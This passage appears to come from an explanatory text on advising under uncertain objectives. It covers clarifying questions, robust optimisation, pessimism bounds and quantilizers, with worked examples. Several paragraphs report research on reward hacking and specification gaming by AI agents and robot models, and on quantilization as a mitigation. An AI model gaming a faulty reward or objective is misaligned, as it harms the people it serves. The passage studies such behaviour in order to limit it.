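
Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be an important use of their method. To decide whether to ask one, an adviser can compare the best expected result after hearing the answer with the best expected result without it. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write the value of a question as

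E[highest expected value given the answer] − highest expected value now.

Suppose the delivery company asks for a route plan without saying what it delivers. If the goods keep well, the company wants to minimise total driving time, and the uneven plan is best. If the goods are chilled, the company needs to keep the longest route short. The even plan costs an extra 40 in wages, and the uneven plan would spoil 200 worth of chilled food. The adviser estimates a 30% chance that the goods are chilled.

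| Policy | Extra cost if the goods keep | Extra cost if they are chilled | Expected extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven plan | 0 | 200 | 60 |
| Even plan | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Ask, then choose | 0 | 40 | 12 |

If the adviser doesn't ask, it should recommend the even plan. Asking lowers the expected cost from 40 to 12, so the question is worth 28, and the adviser should ask if the manager's time and trouble in answering are worth less than that. If the chance of chilled goods were only 2%, the question would be worth 3.20, and a busy manager might prefer not to be interrupted. On a day when the even plan is better on both measures, the question is worth nothing, because neither answer would change the plan.

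This calculation has the same weakness as the inference about objectives. If the adviser never considers that the goods might be chilled, it gives that possibility zero probability, so the question appears useless.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the same comparison to language-model agents, weighing the expected benefit of a question against the user's effort. To estimate that benefit, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has a language model play a user with each plausible set of preferences. The method predicts each simulated user's answer and works out how that answer would change the plan. Both methods run while the model is in use, without retraining.

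### Training language models to ask

Language models rarely point out missing information unprompted, and they often ask the wrong questions when they do ask. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested a model on conversations in which a user's words might refer to more than one object. Before training, the model asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers of further help, such as adding an item to a shopping cart.

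*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes training a small language model with two additional rewards. One is based on how much the user's reply to a question raises another model's probability of the correct answer. The other penalises the model for asking about a clear request or failing to ask about an ambiguous one. The table shows the results on 1,952 questions about financial tables, such as a request for a company's losses that doesn't say which year. The score, which has a maximum of 1, measures how closely the words of the final answer match those of the correct one.

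| Method | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0% | 0% | 0.312 |
| Always ask first | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
| Prompt the model to choose | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.481 |
| Train on example conversations | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| Add the two rewards | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

Only the model trained with the rewards asked more often about ambiguous questions than about clear ones, but it would still interrupt people a good deal. About 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so for every 100 questions the model would ask for clarification about 14 times when it was needed and 22 times when it wasn't. The simulated user knew exactly what was meant and cooperated, which makes asking more useful than it may be with real people.

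Pranav M R and colleagues used image generation to study requests with many missing details. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid 1 to 15 details from each, and rewarded a language model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. With one question per hidden detail, training raised the share recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without asking questions, the trained and untrained models both recovered about 14%, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than better guessing.

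Deciding when to stop asking was harder. When the trained models could choose how many questions to ask, they usually stopped too early and recovered fewer details. *When to Ask, When to Answer* reports a more severe case from one run with a common form of reinforcement learning. The model stopped asking second questions partway through training, and by the end it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three.

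The image study also included a preregistered experiment with 76 people and 456 sessions. The trained assistant helped participants reproduce a reference image significantly better than the untrained one did, with fewer questions and in less time. But the assistant always offered another question and let the participant decide when to stop, so the experiment didn't test its ability to decide when to ask. Participants could also look at the reference image, whereas a household that has never thought about how much it wants in reserve would find the adviser's questions harder to answer.

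Some training aims to reduce uncertainty rather than improve the final choice. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains a language model to imitate a statistical program that always asks the question it expects to be most informative. In a film-recommendation test, the trained model had a normalised rank of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for the best language model previously reported (lower is better). But an informative question doesn't always improve the choice. An adviser could learn a lot by asking what colour the delivery vans are, but the answer wouldn't change the route.

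### Planning for the worst plausible case

If the person can't answer a question, or the adviser doesn't know what to ask, the adviser can still choose a plan that works reasonably well under a range of specifications. Robust optimisation does this by choosing the plan whose worst outcome across a set of plausible inputs is least bad. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski used this method to design their second antenna to tolerate small errors in its settings.

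The flood town can apply the method to a range of flood probabilities. The table shows each option's worst-case cost, in millions, and its regret if the true probability is 0.2.

| Range considered | Do nothing | Sandbags | Wall | Recommendation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 to 0.25 | 5 | 3.5 | 4 | Sandbags | 0 |
| 0.05 to 0.35 | 7 | 4.5 | 4 | Wall | 1 |
| 0.01 to 0.09 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 4 | Do nothing | 1 |

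In the second row, the town pays an extra 1 million for protection against a danger that is less likely than it feared. It might consider that a reasonable price for insurance. In the last row, the town bases its range on the figure of 0.05 from the damaged archive. The range doesn't include the true probability, so planning for its worst case provides no protection.

### Why overestimates do more harm

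Another way to be cautious is to lower the estimated value of options that the adviser knows little about. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, justify this with a bound on regret. As before, *V*(*a*) is the true value of option *a*, *X*(*a*) is its estimate, *b* is the best option and *r* is the one with the highest estimate. Then

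*V*(*b*) − *V*(*r*) ≤ min over *a* of {[*V*(*b*) − *V*(*a*)] + [*V*(*a*) − *X*(*a*)]} + max over *a* of {*X*(*a*) − *V*(*a*)}.

The first term is small if at least one good option isn't badly underestimated. The second is the largest overestimate of any option, so a single large overestimate makes it large.

The bound follows from writing the regret as [*V*(*b*) − *X*(*r*)] + [*X*(*r*) − *V*(*r*)]. Since *r* has the highest estimate, the first bracket is the smallest value of *V*(*b*) − *X*(*a*) over all options *a*, which is the first term of the bound. The second bracket is the overestimate of *r*, which can't exceed the largest overestimate.

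Suppose the best of ten options is worth 10 and the others are worth 5 each. An adviser that underestimates the other nine by 100 each still picks the best one. But if it overestimates one of them by 6, that option appears to be worth 11, and choosing it leaves the person with 5 instead of 10. The bound equals this loss of 5, because its first term is 10 − 11 = −1 and its second is 6.

A pessimistic adviser subtracts a penalty from each estimate, and the penalty is larger where it has less data. If the penalties are large enough that no estimate exceeds the true value, the second term can't be positive. The regret is then no greater than the amount by which the adviser underestimates the best option. To give good advice, the adviser needs good data about one good option instead of all of them. Pessimism is especially useful when there are many options, because having more options makes a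 large overestimate more likely.

Shrinkage also lowers noisy estimates, but it is meant to give the most accurate expected value, whereas pessimism is meant to limit the loss if an estimate is wrong. In the earlier drainage example, subtracting one standard error lowers the estimated saving from 1.5 million to 1 million for the well-tested scheme and from 2.5 million to 0.5 million for the untested one. A pessimistic adviser therefore recommends the well-tested scheme. If both original estimates were correct, the town gives up 1 million in savings. Buckman and colleagues note that the best amount of pessimism is generally between none and the maximum.

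The penalty also covers only the uncertainty the adviser can measure. An adviser that predicts insured losses very precisely will subtract almost nothing, even though its predictions leave out most of the damage the town cares about.

### Cautious selection of answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, applied pessimism to best-of-*n* sampling, where a reward model picks one of many answers. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. This network predicts poorly for unusual answers, so they used its prediction error as a penalty. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the system chose among 512 answers from a small Llama model.

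| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500, harder maths | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three tests, even though the researchers had trained the second network only on school maths. But on the two harder tests, choosing the most typical answer without using the reward model worked better than combining the two. Much of the benefit on those tests may therefore come from relying less on a reward model that was poor at judging the problems. With a better reward model, the same penalty might reject good answers because they were unusual. Yu and colleagues make a similar criticism, that methods which keep the selected answers close to the model's usual ones are too conservative.

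### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit optimisation without knowing where the objective is wrong. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the design, which she called a quantilizer. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take, and ranks them by the stated objective. It then picks at random from the best fraction *q*, with probability proportional to each action's likelihood in the trusted distribution. With *q* = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as *q* approaches zero it behaves like an ordinary optimiser restricted to actions that a person might take.

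Let *γ*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the trusted distribution, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The best fraction has a total probability of *q*, so restricting the choice to that fraction multiplies each action's probability by at most 1/*q*. All other actions get a probability of zero. Therefore *Q*(*a*) ≤ *γ*(*a*)/*q* for every action. If *c*(*a*) ≥ 0 is a cost that the objective leaves out, its expected value is

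Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *γ*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The expected hidden cost is at most 1/*q* times what it would be under the trusted distribution, or ten times for *q* = 0.1.

Suppose an adviser has 1,000 renovation plans that households have carried out, all equally likely. The most expensive is a huge renovation on credit with a hidden cost of 250, and the others have no hidden cost, so the average is 0.25. An adviser that maximises spending always picks the most expensive plan. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 most expensive plans, so it has a 1% chance of picking that one, and its expected hidden cost is 2.5, ten times the average. With *q* = 0.01, the chance rises to 10% and the expected hidden cost to 25.

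An adviser that guards against a wrong objective by choosing at random from the top-ranked options gives worse advice, on average, when the objective is right. If the values of 1,000 options follow a standard normal distribution and the adviser knows them exactly, the best option is worth 3.24 on average, and a random choice from the top 100 is worth about 1.75.

The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. With *q* = 0.1, a disaster that requires two unusual choices in a row could become up to 100 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

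Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, finds that quantilization gives the best guarantee when the objective may leave out unlimited harms but only limited benefits. If the omitted harms are limited and the omitted benefits are not, either imitation or ordinary optimisation gives a better guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation gives any guarantee.

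In Carey's experiments, agents learned three simple video games or simulated tasks from human demonstrations and a faulty score. In all three, the quantilizers earned higher true scores than agents trained to maximise the faulty score. But they clearly beat plain imitation only at making a simulated leg hop forward, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. In a separate simulation, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) found that a quantilizer earned much more true reward than a standard learning agent, though its results varied more.

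*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a related method on robots. A model proposed 75 actions at a time, which were scored for safety and progress. When the robot responded too weakly to commands, it safely completed 48.7% of tasks by always taking the highest-scoring action, and 53.0% by choosing at random with a strong preference for high scores. A much weaker preference lost most of the benefit of scoring the actions.

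The trusted distribution limits how safe a quantilizer can be. In the pneumonia case, past decisions would have been a good baseline. If doctors had sent 1% of patients with asthma home, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would have sent home at most 10% of them, even if it relied on the model that wrongly rated them as low-risk. But a quantilizer that used the health system's past spending as its baseline would have started from the same inequality as the hospital's cost algorithm.
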